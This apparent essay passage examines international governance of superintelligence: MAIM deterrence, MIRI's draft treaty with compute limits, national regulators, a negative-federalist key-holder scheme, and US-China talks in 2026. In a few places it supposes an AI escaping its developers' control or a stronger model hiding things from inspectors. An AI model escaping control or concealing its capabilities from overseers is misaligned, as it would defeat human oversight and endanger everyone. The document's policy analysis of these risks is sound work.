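In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem*, the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold (2025) doubts that rivals could see enough of each other's AI progress for MAIM to work. Spies can count chips and watch data centres, but a better algorithm leaves few outward signs. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials with a model that had needed much less computing infrastructure than its American competitors. A government could miss the next breakthrough of this kind. It could also mistake a chip purchase for an ordinary cloud service as a bid for dominance and attack needlessly. A state that fears being attacked by mistake has a reason to strike first.

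In *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025) of the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, question whether the threat of sabotage would deter anyone. They argue that a state that stops its own programme loses about as much as one whose programme a rival destroys. If, to use invented numbers, winning is worth 100 and the programme costs 5, racing is worthwhile whenever the chance of escaping sabotage is above 5 per cent, unless the saboteurs add further punishment.

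Hendrycks and Khoja reply that even a state determined to race would have to spend heavily on protecting its data centres, which would slow it down. They add that poor intelligence and sudden breakthroughs are dangers of any race to superintelligence, with or without MAIM. This is fair, since states will spy on each other whatever doctrine they adopt. But Hendrycks and Khoja also want governments to become more willing to accept sabotage as self-defence, which could make mistaken attacks more common.

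Past sabotage gives mixed evidence. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, and the political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer later found that the attack pushed Saddam Hussein into a larger and more secret weapons programme. A government that lost a data centre might similarly scatter its computers. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) concludes that AI deterrence would probably be temporary, because better chips and algorithms would keep changing what rivals had to watch.

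Some RAND researchers would rather reduce the need for threats. In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr, whose work on nuclear weapons Deudney used for recessed deterrence, proposes mutual restraint, assurances and resilience in place of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) compares resilience with the measures that steadied the nuclear rivalry of the Cold War. If a country could survive its rival reaching AGI first, it would have less reason to attack. Resilience would help even without an agreement, but this strategy assumes that a country can prepare for a system far more capable than its own.

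### Treaties that cap or ban development

A treaty would replace each state's private judgement with common limits. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) drafted one, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which thinks superintelligence built with present methods would probably kill everyone. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) gives the limits as numbers of arithmetic operations used in training.

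| Operations | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² | No approval or monitoring |
| Above 10²² | Reporting, approval and monitoring |
| Above 10²³, for further training of an existing model | Prohibited |
| Above 10²⁴, for any training | Prohibited |

These limits are strict. By 2025 developers had trained about 30 models with more than 10²⁵ operations each, which is ten times the upper limit. People could keep using existing models, but nobody could train a new one on that scale.

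The draft would control software by regulating chips, which are harder to hide. Owners would have to move any cluster more powerful than 16 H100s, a common type of AI chip, into a monitored facility. Sixteen of these chips running at half their top speed would need about two weeks to reach the lower threshold and four years to reach the upper one. But Scher and colleagues estimate that better algorithms cut the computing needed for a given capability to a third each year. At that rate, after about two and a half years, a single chip could do work that now takes 16.

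They therefore want to restrict research as well, which they expect to affect thousands or tens of thousands of people. Governments would check compliance through interviews, intelligence gathering and whistleblower protections. Scher and colleagues accept that a state could abuse such powers, but they argue that the present course is worse because it could leave between one and ten people in control of a superintelligence. That reply is strong if superintelligence is close, but otherwise people would live with the surveillance for decades in return for a smaller benefit.

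An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would run the treaty by unanimous agreement. Training above the lower threshold would need approval from both American and Chinese on-site inspectors. Deudney wants a similar arrangement for nuclear weapons, in which several authorities must all consent. But for other countries, the arrangement would look more like a hierarchy led by two states. They would have no vote unless the council admitted them. The treaty also allows cyberattacks and even military strikes on facilities where people are trying to build superintelligence, though only in an emergency or after other measures fail.

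Council members could also use the veto to protect themselves. If China cheated, it could block a ruling against itself, and the United States would have to decide alone whether to attack. The treaty would then work much like MAIM, though with better information.

Under MIRI's terms, a member could leave after 12 months' notice, during which the others could make sure it did not keep the means to build superintelligence. Deudney would let members leave with their capacity to rearm intact. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, suggests a fixed term and a right to withdraw in extraordinary circumstances. During the term, a new organisation would work out when to relax the limits. Withdrawal would require four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a leading AI data centre so far, so that members could respond before an outsider caught up.

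*New AI safety treaty paper out* describes a lighter treaty, in which crossing a computing threshold would trigger audits and close oversight rather than a ban. Companies and states would give up less, but they could still build the systems that most worry MIRI if the auditors approved.

All these treaties leave open who would control superintelligence if it ever became safe to build. Scher and colleagues suggest a globally monitored development project as one condition for lifting their ban, but such a project would raise Forethought's problem again.

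### Divided authority inside each country

A treaty between governments does little to restrain a president or party leader who controls the country's AI. *Local detours on a narrow path* examines a plan to give each country an independent regulator that could stop training runs, revoke licences, prosecute individuals and, in extreme cases, dissolve a company and auction its assets. It accepts that this independence makes sense in theory.

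These powers would restrain companies, but somebody would also have to restrain the regulator. If a president could dismiss its head, the president could use it to close every laboratory except a loyal one. Calhoun distinguished the power to prevent from the power to act, and a regulator could be given only the first, so that it could stop a dangerous system but not run one. Courts could decide on prosecutions, and the government could be required to get the legislature's consent before using the most capable models. In China, the courts, the legislature and the regulators all answer to the Communist Party, so a similar division of powers would be mostly formal.

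### A negative-federalist sketch

Deudney has not extended his nuclear design to AI. The following sketch is a construction from his theory, not a proposal by him or by anyone else named here. A union on his principles would require four things:

1. The same prohibitions would bind every member, every company and the union's own bodies. None could train or run a system above an agreed limit on its own decision.
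2. Members would pass matching domestic laws at the same time. These would make officials and executives personally liable and protect employees who reported violations.
3. Several people in different countries and branches of government would hold separate keys to the largest permitted systems, and would have to agree before anyone trained or used one.
4. No central body would hold the strongest model. Inspectors would examine systems where they stood, using computers that belonged to the members.

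The test from the start of the section gives a different answer for each plan.

| Plan | Who restrains whom | Who may end up unrestrained |
|---|---|---|
| Forethought's coalition | Member governments, by voting | The coalition, in its dealings with outsiders |
| MAIM | Rival powers, by threatening sabotage | Each government at home |
| MIRI's treaty | The United States and China, by veto | The two of them acting together |
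| Negative-federalist sketch | Members, key-holders and national courts | A member that builds a powerful system in secret |

The third requirement depends on how many keys it takes to approve a system. As an invented example, suppose five key-holders decide independently, and each approves a safe system 90 per cent of the time and a dangerous one 20 per cent of the time.

| Keys needed | Chance that a safe system passes | Chance that a dangerous system passes |
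|---|---|---|
| All five | 59% | 0.03% |
| Any four | 92% | 0.7% |
| Any three | 99% | 6% |

Requiring all five key-holders to agree would repeat the mistake of the Polish parliament, where one deputy could block everything. Requiring four of the five looks much better, but only if the key-holders are independent. Allies tend to vote together, and if all five relied on advice from copies of the same AI model, the union would in effect have one key.

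The keys also pose a technical problem. Finke describes proposals for states to hold keys to each other's AI infrastructure, so that any state could halt development by withholding its key, but does not assume that states will be able to do this. The fourth requirement also has a drawback, because inspectors without the strongest model might miss what a stronger one was hiding. Members could lend the inspectors a capable model for a single inspection, but the inspectors would then have to trust the lender.

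### Why a lead matters more

In the nuclear timing example, a cheater that the others detected after three weeks was the only armed state for three weeks. Once the others had a few warheads, they could deter the cheater again, even if it had more. Britain can still deter Russia, which has roughly twenty times as many warheads.

AI could work differently. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that AI capability doubles every 8 weeks in every state developing it. A state with a hidden head start of *h* weeks is then ahead by a factor of 2^(*h*/8).

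| Hidden start | Lead |
|---|---|
| 3 weeks | 1.3 times |
| 8 weeks | 2 times |
| 26 weeks | 9.5 times |
| 52 weeks | 91 times |

Once the rival starts, as long as both double every 8 weeks, the ratio between them stays the same and the absolute gap grows. If the leader's AI speeds up its own research, so that it doubles every 6 weeks while the rival's still takes 8, a lead of 1.3 times grows to almost 6 times within a year.

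The example also shows why inspectors would have to stay while a member was leaving a treaty. A state that trained in secret throughout a 12-month notice period would end it about 91 times ahead of states that kept the rules.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) compares the two kinds of race formally. Let *V* be the value of winning, *D* the cost of a nuclear war, *I* the cost of preparing for one, and *p* the chance that a first strike destroys all the weapons that could retaliate. A first strike breaks even when

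*pV* − (1 − *p*)*D* − *I* = 0,

so *V* must be at least (*I* + (1 − *p*)*D*)/*p*. Take *D* = 100 and *I* = 1. If *p* is 90 per cent, striking first pays for any prize above about 12. If *p* is 10 per cent, the prize has to be worth 910. Weapons that can survive an attack therefore make attacking pointless. In the paper's model of a race to AGI, nobody can retaliate, because the winner dominates the loser completely. If the winner's AI escapes control, the loser suffers that disaster too.

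It is a large assumption that a lead in AI would bring complete domination. Finke puts American models about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. With a doubling time of 8 weeks, that would be about a 14-fold lead, yet it has not let the United States dictate to China. A rival can also erase a lead overnight by stealing the model, which nobody can do with an arsenal of warheads. A lead becomes dangerous if AI can disable a rival's weapons or computers once it reaches some level of capability. A state that reached that level even three weeks before its rivals might then be able to dominate them.

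### The world-state objection in its AI form

Craig's objection to the nuclear union applies even more strongly to AI. A hidden AI system could matter more than a few hidden warheads, so states would want greater certainty that nobody was cheating. Perhaps only an authority that could inspect every large computer, and that had a better AI than any cheater, could give them that certainty. Such an authority would be a world government, and it would control the strongest AI.

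Emery-Xu, Jordan and Trager (2024), in *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence*, give two arguments for this view. They find no clear case in which major powers restricted the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute. The 1972 ban on biological weapons fits their claim, since the main powers had nuclear weapons as a substitute, and the Soviet Union ran a huge secret programme anyway. They also note that inspection can make a cyberweapon much less useful by revealing it to a rival, whereas explosives still work after an inspector has counted them. An international monopoly on the most advanced AI would need less invasive monitoring, though they acknowledge that it might erode national sovereignty.

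One answer is for members to monitor AI chips and leave most software alone, so inspectors do not have to find every copy of every program. MIRI points out that NVIDIA designs most AI chips and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes them on ASML's machines. Monitoring chips can work while production remains this concentrated and large models need thousands of chips, but it becomes less effective as algorithms improve or new chip factories open.

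Members could also enforce the rules by cutting off a violator's chips, repairs and keys, which is much less dangerous than sending an army. This would work better against a country that imports its chips than against one that makes them. Each member could also keep the ability to resume development, as in recessed deterrence, but given the arithmetic above, that would help only if the other members detected cheating within weeks.

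A world government with nuclear weapons would still depend on people's obedience, but one with superintelligence might not. Deudney's argument against giving dangerous power to a single guardian is therefore stronger for AI than for nuclear weapons, even though his alternative, mutual restraint, is harder to build. Anyone who thinks mutual restraint is impossible for AI still has to explain how an AI monopolist would be restrained. Emery-Xu and colleagues conclude that it is too soon to say whether non-proliferation, verified limits or a monopoly is the most feasible.

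### Where governments and laboratories stand in late 2026

On 25 September 2026, during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the White House announced that the United States and China had agreed to a channel for reporting incidents and a dialogue on the risks and benefits of "super intelligence", President Trump's preferred name for AI. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said both leaders had agreed to use that term, but *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the Chinese version of the announcement, which still called it AI.

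The next exchange was due in November. In the middle of that month, EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reported that the US treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted each side to be able to warn the other promptly about serious incidents involving its models. Neither government had said publicly who would staff the channel or what would happen after a warning. The channel does not restrain either government, but it could prevent the kind of misunderstanding Arnold fears. MIRI lists secure contacts between officials as an early step towards its treaty, well before verified limits on training.

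Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act in the US Congress in September, and it had not become law by early December. Reason magazine, which opposes the bill, reported in November that it would also outlaw systems with certain "precursor" traits and pause advanced development. Such a law would restrain American companies but not Chinese ones. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company might catch up in about six months.

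Laboratories have begun to delay some work voluntarily. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* on 30 November that the company had delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks to improve security and alignment. It will also wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research on AI capabilities. Competitors do not have to follow, and Anthropic can reverse these decisions. Forecasters at the AI Futures Project estimated in December that the training delay would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days.
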